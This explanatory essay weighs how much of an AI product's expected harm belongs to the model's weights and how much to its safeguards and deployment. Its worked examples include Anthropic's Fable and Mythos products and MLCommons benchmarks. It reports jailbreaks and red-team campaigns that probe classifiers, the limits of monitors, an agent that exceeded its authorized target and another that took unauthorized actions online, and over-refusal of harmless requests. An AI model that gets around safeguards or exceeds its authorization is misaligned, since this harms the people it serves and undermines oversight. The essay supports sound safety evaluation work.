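# Whether safeguards and monitors count toward an AI model or its deployment in estimates of harm

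## The model, its safeguards and how expected harm is calculated

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on text and other data. Most people use a model through a product, such as a chat website or an agent, a system in which the model takes actions like running code or sending email. The developer or the company running the product usually adds programs that block dangerous requests, has staff investigate suspicious activity, and limits what the model can access. These measures reduce the harm the product does without changing the weights.

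Developers, regulators and customers want to know how much harm an AI system is likely to cause, but the estimate can easily differ by a factor of twenty depending on whether it includes safeguards and monitors. Suppose a model often helps with dangerous requests, but a filter catches nearly all of that help before it reaches anyone. One analyst calls the model dangerous and the filter good, while another looks at the harm that got through and calls the model safe. They may agree on every number but disagree about credit, meaning the share of a reduction in harm that each assigns to one cause.

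### What an evaluator can measure

An estimate of harm could apply to any of three things. The helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained to answer every request. Developers make it for testing, because testers can learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. The trained model is the released weights, including refusals and any other behavior learned in training, with nothing added around them. The deployed system is the trained model together with its safeguards, tools, permissions and users.

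Anthropic reported on all three in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that publishes its tests of the new model. When tested on running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained model kept refusing. In tests of harmful requests, the fully trained model did better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them.

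Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "without safeguards", which people use for both the helpful-only model and the trained model. Both uses occur on a single page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Anthropic writes there that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". But Mythos 5.1 is a trained model that refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's safeguards as more permissive than Fable's, which implies that it has some.

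OpenAI was more specific when it announced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. In a test built around difficult or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The 48% figure already reflects what Sol learned in training about staying in bounds, so a reader who mistook it for a helpful-only result would overrate that training. It excludes the effect of the protections around the model, so reading it as a product result would make the product look worse than it is.

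The terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation", meaning before and after a developer applies safeguards, have the same defect, because sources differ on whether a trained refusal counts as a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a taxonomy from an industry body, divides tests into "maximal capability" evaluations, which developers run before adding guardrails to find out what protections the model needs, and "safeguard evaluations", which they run afterwards to decide about release. Safeguard evaluations include tests of both the trained model and the deployed system. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, instead distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people manage to do with its help in its explainer on safety evaluations. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't specify which version was tested, since testers could run either kind of test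 on a helpful-only model or a finished product.

Testers sometimes have good reason to remove safeguards. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that safeguards can suppress the behavior an evaluator wants to observe, but that relaxing them creates other risks during the test.

For agents, the deployed system needs to be divided further. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark, separates the model from its harness, the control layer that feeds it instructions and tool results, and from the environment in which it acts. The same model can run in many harnesses, each with different tools and risks, so it can have any number of expected-harm figures as a deployed system. A figure is hard to interpret if the harness isn't specified.

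### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The most widely endorsed classification of safeguards is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from over 100 experts. It groups safeguards by when they are applied. Some are "baked into the model parameters" during development by removing dangerous material from the training data, training on human ratings, training the model to withstand attacks, and "unlearning", which tries to suppress a harmful capability the model has already learned. Others are external and operate during deployment, such as content filters, monitors, human approval and sandboxing (closing an agent off from the outside world). A further group, including watermarks, helps people trace AI systems and their output in circulation. An earlier update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International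 AI Safety Report*, also separated training safeguards from deployment safeguards, and counted classifiers, filters and monitors as deployment safeguards.

Under this scheme, a trained refusal is a safeguard in the model's weights. Almost every commercial chatbot therefore has safeguards, so the word "safeguards" needs a qualifier each time.

Four kinds of safeguard outside the weights come up often. An AI assistant that reads and answers email for a small company can illustrate them.

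- A classifier is a separate program or model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful and can block them. In the office, one checks every draft and holds back any that contains a customer's card number.
- A monitor is a process that reviews the model's activity, during or after the event, and alerts someone or stops it. Here it goes through the assistant's log each evening and warns the manager about any contract that went to an unknown address.
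- A permission limit restricts what an agent can reach or do. The assistant can write messages but cannot delete any.
- A rate limit caps how many requests a user or agent can make in a given time: the assistant can send at most 50 messages an hour.

All of these safeguards have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that content filters need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. People who approve an agent's decisions are slow and tend to trust the system too much. A sandbox prevents harm by stopping the agent from acting outside it, so it doesn't suit tasks that require such actions.

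The boundary between the weights and the safeguards outside them is also not always clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse more conservatively when OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high risk. The flag comes from outside the weights, and it and the trained refusal behavior each have little effect without the other. Similarly, the safety instructions on claude.ai are a few paragraphs of text that would be easy to delete, but they work only because training has made the model responsive to them.

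### The formula

Expected harm is the sum, over kinds of harm, of how often one expects each to occur times how severe it is. To see what a safeguard contributes, it helps to break "how often" into parts:

H = Σₖ Nₖ × pₖ × (1 − bₖ) × sₖ

The index k labels the kinds of harm, such as a leaked contract or a deleted archive. N is the number of chances the model gets to do that kind of harm in some period, such as a month. It depends on exposure, meaning how often people use the model, who they are and what access the model has. The model's disposition, p, is the probability that the trained model acts harmfully when it has the chance. Safeguards outside the weights stop a share b of those harmful acts. Trained refusals do not belong in b because p already reflects them, and counting them twice would make the system look safer than it is. The average severity of the acts that get through is s.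 Adding up different kinds of harm requires a common unit for s, so someone has to judge how many deleted archives are as bad as one leaked contract.

Each safeguard changes a particular term. A rate limit lowers N. A permission limit also lowers N if it rules out a harmful action entirely. For example, an assistant that cannot delete email has no chances to delete the archive. A permission limit that only reduces the damage, such as a $50 spending cap, lowers s instead. A classifier raises b.

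A monitor raises b only if someone acts in time. The evening review of the email log can find the leaked contract, but by then a stranger has it. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful acts and staff step in soon enough for a third of those flags, the monitor on its own gives a b of 0.30. The 90% measures only detection, so it shouldn't be used as b in the formula.

Training can change s as well as p. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models to give the safe part of an answer instead of a flat refusal, then had another model grade how harmful the remaining failures were. On malicious prompts, the trained models failed less often, with fewer high-severity failures and more low-severity ones. When they did fail, they gave malicious users less information they could act on. Severity therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the deployment.

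Published safety scores often include part of this formula. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, scores a response by multiplying three numbers: the question's hazard level, from 1 to 5; 0 for a refusal or 1 for any other response; and a value from 0.25 to 1 for how usable and new the information is. For the most hazardous questions, a full answer scores 5, a vague answer 1.25 and a refusal 0. These factors roughly cover p and s. The score leaves out how many people will ask and whether a filter might catch the answer, so a low score does not by itself mean little harm.

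Leaving out N matters most when a model is used very heavily. A model that gives one harmful answer per million chances will give about 1,000 over a billion chances, yet an ordinary test of a few thousand prompts would most likely find none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate such small probabilities, intended for models that serve hundreds of millions of users.

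### Two models and a classifier

This example has one kind of harm, with N = 10,000 and s = 1. Model A acts harmfully on 20% of its chances, and its developer ships it with a classifier that stops 95% of those acts. Model B acts harmfully on 2% of its chances and has no safeguard outside its weights.

A: 10,000 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.95) × 1 = 100 units of harm

B: 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 200 units of harm

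A without its classifier: 10,000 × 0.20 × 1 × 1 = 2,000 units of harm

As people use them, A does half as much harm as B. Without the classifier, A would do ten times as much harm as B. The ranking depends entirely on b. The two models tie when the classifier stops 90% of A's harmful acts, and if it stops less than that, B is the safer product.

Whether it is safe to assume 95% depends on where the number came from. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents, includes a test of two well-regarded safeguard models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B detected 50.5% of the unsafe instructions and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 10.9%. If those were the values of b for model A, its harm would be 990 or 1,782 units, far above B's 200. Detecting an unsafe instruction is not quite the same as stopping a harmful act, so the substitution is only illustrative. Still, the results are a reason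 not to measure b on chatbot prompts and then use that value for an agent that does someone's accounts.

Estimates can also go wrong by confusing attempts with attackers. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. If each try were independent and equally likely to work, that would mean a success rate of about 7% per try. A developer could advertise 93% protection and a critic could object that half of sophisticated attackers succeed, and both would be describing the same system. The formula can handle either figure, provided N and b use the same unit, whether attempts or attackers.

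The terms also affect one another, which the multiplication does not show. Restricting a model to vetted customers lowers N, but it probably lowers p too, since vetted customers make fewer malicious requests. A classifier that catches the worst cases most reliably lowers the average severity of what remains. Several safeguards may catch the same acts, so their values of b do not simply add up or multiply.

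### Four conventions for credit

People who estimate harm follow one of four conventions, often without saying which. Applied to models A and B, they give these results:

| Convention | Model A | Model B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the model only with what is in the weights | 2,000 units | 200 units | Comparing models or training methods |
| Credit the model with everything its developer ships with it | 100 units | 200 units | Choosing a finished product |
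| Credit the deployment with everything outside the weights | 1,900 units removed | None removed | Deciding which safeguards to pay for and maintain |
| Give separate figures | 2,000 before, 100 after | 200 before, 200 after | Planning for the loss of a safeguard |

Counting only the weights makes model A look worse, but it is the right method for a company that plans to build its own product on A. The classifier may not come with the weights, and the company's customers would then face the 2,000. Counting only the weights is also the fair way to compare how well two training methods worked.

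If a model is credited with the safeguards around it, the same weights can receive different safety grades. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched its AILuminate chatbot benchmark in December 2024, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported. In the English-language grades published in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large 24.11 gets "Fair" through its programming interface and "Good" with output moderation added. "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. A smaller Mistral model moves up in the same way. For the French-language version, MLCommons lists "bare models" and "AI systems" separately and advises readers to go by the grade for the configuration they use. This is sensible advice for buyers, who have little reason to care which component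 of a finished product prevented the harm. It also means that a claim about how safe Mistral Large is should specify the configuration.

Crediting safeguards to the deployment draws the same boundary around the model as the weights-only convention, but it also reports the effect of what lies outside that boundary, including limits that the customer sets and the developer never sees. This is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on safeguards. OpenAI describes alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, as the primary lever against misbehavior by its models, and monitoring as an additional layer. It still runs monitors on all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment, at what it calls a significant computing cost. Whether the monitors are worth that cost depends on how much of the harm remaining after training they prevent, which a single figure for the whole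 product cannot show.

Separate figures take more work, but only they help estimate the harm when a safeguard fails. The right figure depends on which safeguard it is. If A's classifier goes offline for a month, the relevant figure is the trained model's 2,000. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, 2,000 is too low, because whoever holds the weights can also train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors could strip the safeguards from stolen models just as they can from openly released ones, though they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. For stolen or published weights, the planner needs the helpful-only model's figure. If A's helpful-only version acts harmfully on 90% of its chances, the same 10,000 chances produce 9,000 units of harm without a classifier.

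How much of the reduction in harm is credited to training and how much to the classifier depends on which the analyst counts first. A goes from 9,000 units with the helpful-only model to 100 with the deployed system, a reduction of 8,900. If training is counted first, it removes 7,000 units and the classifier removes 1,900. If the classifier is counted first, and is still assumed to stop 95%, it removes 8,550 and training removes 350. Both calculations are correct. The levels (9,000 for the helpful-only model, 2,000 for the trained model and 100 for the deployed system) are the same in either order, and publishing them lets readers work out whichever shares they need.

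## The dispute over whether safety is a property of a model

The figure of 2,000 units for model A without its classifier would change if different people used the model for different work. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this dependence on use is fundamental. With a few exceptions, they wrote, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context of use.

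### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs malicious software. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of a phishing email can be ordinary, such as a note about an urgent deadline with a request to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model is never given, so the only way to make a model refuse every request for a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

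The general argument goes as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it afterwards.
2. A malicious user can leave out of the request everything that would reveal the purpose.
3. The model then gets the same request from honest and malicious users and has to treat them alike.
4. If it answers, it helps the malicious users. If it refuses, it fails the honest ones.
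5. Defenses against misuse therefore belong mainly in places where more of the context is visible.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to biological weapons too. They wrote that information about pathogens was already easy to find online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result. Most questions about those steps are general synthetic biology questions. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist. The same problem arises with disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

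Because of the phrase "to be sure", the argument shows only that training cannot bring misuse to zero. Training may still greatly reduce how much misuse succeeds, depending on how often attackers need to ask something revealing. A model that refuses only the most revealing questions will still help some attackers, but it may slow or stop others, and an estimate of expected harm should count that effect.

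The essay makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorized copyrighted text. It originally also listed sexual images of adults made without their consent. A reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented, so Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the exception. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify. This is a significant concession because the model lacks the context in both cases, so the decision to train a refusal depends on how much honest users would lose.

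Narayanan and Kapoor favor putting defenses where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. They also favor monitoring by whoever hosts the model. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack has happened, has much more information than a model judging one request. But they noted that developers had published little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

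The host's monitor is part of the deployed system, but the email scanner usually belongs to the victim's employer or email provider, which may have no dealings with the AI company. What the scanner catches therefore should not count toward the safety of either the model or its deployment.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, replied on May 2, 2024, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agreed with many of the essay's points but argued that it makes sense to apply some safety interventions to the model and others to the system or its context. Choosing between them takes care, and O'Keefe thought blanket statements that exclude either were unhelpful.

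The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that testing and aligning models was not useless, but that safety had to be much broader. They would need a special reason to put a safeguard in the weights, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

O'Keefe's position looks stronger for agents than for chatbots. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and its authors said the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. If an agent deletes a customer's files without being asked, no malicious user has hidden anything from it. Such failures depend on the agent's disposition, which training can change.

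An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and sends the link also has context that a model writing only the email lacks, although a careful criminal could split the job between several accounts. O'Keefe's later work is about what agents should do with such knowledge. In Law-Following AI, a proposal described in Reletter's listing of O'Keefe's newsletter, *Jural Networks*, developers would design agents to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for want them to.

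The deployment can also supply the missing context. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the fact that the same request can be harmless or harmful. Safety systems that consider context usually infer it from the request itself, so users can easily fake it. The paper proposes checks that are harder to fake, such as verifying a user's identity or institution. A verified virologist could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. This weakens the claim that AI companies can't distinguish honest users from malicious ones, but it supports the claim that they have to do so outside the weights.

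### Comparing models across stated contexts

If safety depends on context, it might seem that nobody can compare two models without choosing a deployment. That doesn't follow. A car's fuel consumption depends on the driver and the road, and regulators handle this by testing every car on the same driving cycle. For models, the equivalent is a stated set of contexts, each weighted by its share of use:

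H(m) = Σ꜀ w꜀ × H(m, c)

Here H(m, c) is the expected harm from model m in context c, and w is the weight of that context. Suppose model C causes 10 units of harm per month as a customer-service chatbot and 40 as a laboratory assistant, while model D causes 20 in either job. C is safer if customer service makes up more than two-thirds of use, and otherwise D is at least as safe. Calling either one "the safer model" therefore assumes a mix of uses. But a model E that causes 5 units in customer service and 15 in the laboratory is safer than both C and D for any mix of these two jobs.

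A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gave the example of a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. If the standard had never existed, most people would say that the car was exactly as safe, though using the rod would have been less wise. Similarly, a model's disposition doesn't change when someone writes down a list of contexts, but the list is needed to measure the disposition and decide whether it is good enough.

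However, the phishing example reveals a flaw in many comparisons. If a benchmark counts every persuasive email as a failure, a model that writes no emails gets the best score, though that score would reflect uselessness more than safety. A harm score for a trained model therefore needs a second score for how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### What each view implies for credit

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a harm score belongs to a deployment. O'Keefe holds that an analyst can assign part of it to the model, and one way to find that part is to swap models while keeping everything else fixed. Model A, with its classifier, causes 100 units of harm. If model B replaces it and the classifier also stops 95% of B's harmful acts, the total is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 units, or 90 less. Without the classifier, the same swap would lower harm from 2,000 units to 200, a reduction of 1,800.

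The swap makes a difference of 90 units in one deployment and 1,800 in the other, so the difference depends on the deployment as well as the models. The ratio between the models is ten to one in both deployments. It could reasonably be considered a property of the models, provided that the classifier works equally well on both and people ask both for the same things. If B's rare failures are the subtle ones that a classifier misses, the ratio will also differ between deployments.

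In the extreme case, almost none of a system's safety comes from its model. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post that treats safety as a property of the system, describes an application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Even a highly capable or malicious model could do little damage through those two answers, so replacing it with a better-behaved one would prevent almost no harm. Few commercial agents are this restricted, because customers pay for what agents can do.

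Narayanan and Kapoor also want analysts to subtract the harm that would happen anyway. They call the remainder "marginal risk", the increase over the risk from existing models and other technology. If a deployment leads to 100 units of harm, and criminals would have caused 60 of them with older tools, the deployment added 40. On this basis, they and others had judged that the openly released models of early 2024 added little risk in automated detection of software vulnerabilities but a substantial amount in sexual images made without consent.

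Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers should bear some of the costs of misuse even when the defenses against it belong outside the model. They suspect that companies like to treat safety as a model property because it would limit their liability to cases where the model's own protections fail.

By 2025 the same disagreement was shaping proposals for regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor now described AI as a "normal technology", and *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) associates that view with strengthening existing rules and institutions to regulate applications. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that laws for the most advanced AI target large developers as organizations, rather than models or uses. A regulator following that approach could assess a developer's training and safeguards together, without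 first working out how much each reduces harm, but would still miss what customers add or remove.

### How AILuminate separates models from systems

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark is an example of a safety test with a stated context. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) limit it to general-purpose chatbots, single prompts with single responses, and 12 categories of hazard. They assume a user who has little or moderate technical knowledge and is either malicious or vulnerable, and they ask readers to treat the results strictly as measurements of systems. Because the benchmark scores only the text of a response, it would miss most of the harm in the phishing example, where the email looks innocent.

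MLCommons lists bare models and AI systems separately in its Chinese results as well as its French ones. The bare models have no external guardrails or moderation filtering prompts or responses, so they are trained models in the sense used here. The AI systems may combine one or more models with guardrails, filters and other moderation. The Chinese results come from an unfinished version of the benchmark, for which MLCommons withheld the systems' names.

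| Language | AI systems | Bare models |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 Very Good | 2 Good |
| Chinese (demo) | 2 Very Good | 1 Very Good, 10 Good, 2 Fair |

The systems did better as a group, but this is weak evidence that their safeguards were the reason. There are only three, and the French system, Mistral Large with output moderation, has no version without safeguards on the list for comparison. Its underlying model may differ from those of the other two.

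MLCommons puts the English results in a single list and labels each entry as a standalone model, a model reached through a programming interface, an interface with optional settings turned on, or a "recipe" assembled according to the developer's instructions. Systems in the list do not always get better grades than standalone models. Gemma 2 9b, a small standalone model, got Very Good, while GPT-4o got Good through its interface.

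Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good in English when moderation was added, which is a better test because the model stayed the same. But each grade covers such a wide range that the moderation could have stopped anywhere from almost none of the violations to 83% of them (a fall from 3 times the reference system's rate to 0.5 times). Ghosh and colleagues warn that errors by the software that judges responses can make a result's margin of error span several grades. They also note that developers can put extra safeguards behind an interface, so the Fair grade may not describe the bare model either.

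Customers can still tell which component they need. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) announced a separate classifier that sorts text into nine categories and that customers can adapt to their own standards.

Changing the assumed user alters the grades more than adding moderation did. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, testers rewrote prompts using jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a system's protections. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade than they had for ordinary prompts, and none got a higher one. Three systems had tied at Very Good on ordinary prompts, but with jailbreaks two fell to Good and one to Fair. But 29 systems fell by exactly one grade, so their order relative to one another stayed the same. This is what one would expect if context strongly affects the absolute level of harm but has less effect on how systems rank.

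The ranking may be less stable when attackers adapt. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early study in which the company PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others. An attacker who picks the best technique for each system could therefore produce a different ranking from one who uses the same list on all of them.

MLCommons also restricts how companies can advertise their grades. The advertised system must have the same weights, safety features and system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as the tested one. If a company changes only the system prompt, it has to present the changed system as untested. Under that rule, Anthropic could not advertise Claude Fable 5.1's grade as a grade for Claude Mythos 5.1, even though the two have identical weights.

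## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released the same weights as two products: Claude Fable, for general use, and Claude Mythos, for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Mythos has looser safeguards in some areas. If the two behave differently on the same prompts, the cause must lie outside the weights, so comparing them is useful for working out how much of a product's safety to credit to the model.

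### The releases

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies that defend critical software, through a program named Project Glasswing. It held the model back from everyone else until it had stronger protections against misuse. On June 9, Anthropic launched a successor in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to let some biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still on, so "Mythos 5" could mean either of two configurations.

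Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards three times in the next two months. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, one safeguard at launch altered the model's behavior on requests for help with building advanced AI models, without notifying the user. Two days later, Anthropic replaced it with a classifier like the others. Then a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both products. They returned around July 1, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Fable blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic had made the original biology classifier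 broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

An estimate of harm made for Fable 5 in early June would therefore not apply to the Fable 5 that people used in August. An estimate for a deployed system should include a date as well as a product name.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable. Organizations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos through two verification programs, which Anthropic had recently expanded. The most detailed safeguard figures are in the system card for version 5.1.

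### What happens when a classifier triggers

For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 handles a request in these steps:

1. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the escalated conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
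3. If there is no block, Fable answers.
4. If there is a block, most products pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answers instead.

The design follows earlier work on two-stage classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because it only escalates a conversation and doesn't refuse anything. The second stage is more accurate and costs more to run, but it processes only a small part of the traffic.

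After a block, Anthropic's apps use the fallback automatically and notify the user. Through the main programming interface, the request fails by default, with a stated reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. That average describes ordinary customers, and the rate can be very different for particular kinds of work. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that several outside organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. The 5% figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the classifiers catch, since a classifier that triggered at random in 4% of sessions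 would also stay below 5%.

The formula for expected harm needs another term to handle a fallback, because passing a request to another model is not the same as stopping it. For one kind of harm:

H = N × [(1 − f) × p₁ × s₁ + f × p₂ × s₂]

Here f is the share of chances that the classifiers pass to the fallback model. The first model's disposition and average severity on the requests it keeps are p₁ and s₁, and the fallback model's on the requests it receives are p₂ and s₂. If the product blocks requests outright, the second part is zero. If it passes them to Opus 4.8, the result depends on how Opus behaves and how much damage its help can do. The approach relies on Opus being too weak to do much damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

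Estimates of how dangerous Fable is in the hands of a hacker differ between the two modes. In June, Anthropic ran cyberattack tests with Fable 5 set to block, and the model made no progress on them. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1, with its fallback, performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Blocking is the default setting in the programming interface, while the app uses the fallback.

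### Which configuration Anthropic tested

In the September card, Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 for evaluations meant to show what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 for those meant to show what the public gets. Some tests used neither product in its released form.

| Evaluation of version 5.1 | What Anthropic or its testers ran | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Online influence campaigns | A version with reduced harmlessness training | Helpful-only model |
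| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | Trained model |
| Harmful requests | The shared weights without classifiers or monitors, with and without the claude.ai system prompt | Trained model, then trained model plus prompt |
| Attempts to get past the cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its classifiers | Deployed system |
| Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 with its fallback, with and without extra protections | Deployed system with some parts missing |
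| Main audit of the model's behavior | Mythos 5.1 | Trained model |
| Smaller audit with safeguards on | Fable 5.1 with all classifiers and fallback, and Mythos 5.1 with all classifiers except the cyber ones | Two deployed systems |

Anthropic said it turned the safeguards off for the cyberattack tests because the underlying capability matters most to its risk assessment and because vetted cybersecurity users will have access to that capability. It relied partly on the main behavioral audit when it rated the risk from misaligned models as "low".

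The table helps explain why the card describes Mythos 5.1 both as having no safeguards and as having more permissive ones. Its safeguards were off in the cyberattack tests, but most of its classifiers were on in the smaller audit. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic defines "Mythos 5.1" as the model without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" as the model on claude.ai, but puts both results in a row labeled Fable 5.1. Readers therefore have to go by the description of each run.

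All of these versions of Mythos have trained refusals. Mythos 5.1, running as a coding agent without the production safeguards, refused 90.3% of malicious requests and completed 98.4% of sensitive but permitted ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had also turned off only the cyber safeguards when it ran a test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

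### How well the cyber safeguards hold

The classifiers restrict a substantial capability. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control) in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for the generally available Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published no equivalent figure for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers triggered on all its cyberattack tests and the result would have been roughly Opus 4.8's. To work out how much capability the classifiers remove, readers have to subtract Opus 4.8's result, which is in a different card.

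Anthropic measured coverage as the share of harmful cyber examples that each product's safeguards flagged. Fable 5.1 got the maximum score. This is good evidence that its classifiers recognize the kinds of request Anthropic had in mind, but the test can't measure any improvement in later versions, and it doesn't cover people who disguise what they want.

Coverage also depends on policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. Fable 5 had stricter rules. If an analyst counts a source-code search as harmful and Anthropic doesn't, they will disagree about the share of harmful acts that the classifiers stop, even if they agree about what the classifiers blocked.

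For robustness, Anthropic hired outside firms to try to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic's review found that in all of them Fable had answered only requests that its policy allows. Four of the 11 led to a working exploit, each time with a weaker second model supplying the critical steps.
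- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that asked for information on 200 harmful or dual-use topics. It got useful answers on two, both dual-use.

The four working exploits are an example of the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described, because no single request revealed its purpose. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable material unaided, but it reports no test of this. If they could have, Fable added almost no marginal risk in those cases.

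These tests can't show how much of the protection came from the classifiers. Gray Swan's attacker got useful answers to 1% of its queries from a product that had both trained refusals and classifiers. If the trained model alone would have helped with 10% of the queries, the classifiers stopped 90% of that help, but if it would have helped with 50%, they stopped 98%. Running the same queries on Mythos with its cyber safeguards off would show how much the classifiers stopped, and this would be easy because both products use the same model.

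The failure to find a jailbreak in testing is also weaker evidence of safety than the number of hours suggests. Before the June launch, Anthropic reported that outside bug hunters had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks), though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one. The jailbreak that led to the export controls came to light within weeks of the launch.

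### The system prompt on claude.ai

Anthropic's tests of harmful requests most clearly measure the effect of a single safeguard, the system prompt, on fixed weights. Testers sent single prompts in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the one that claude.ai uses. Neither run included classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic published the percentage of responses that were harmless; the rest helped with the harmful request.

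| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses with the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt removed about 91% of the harmful responses, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

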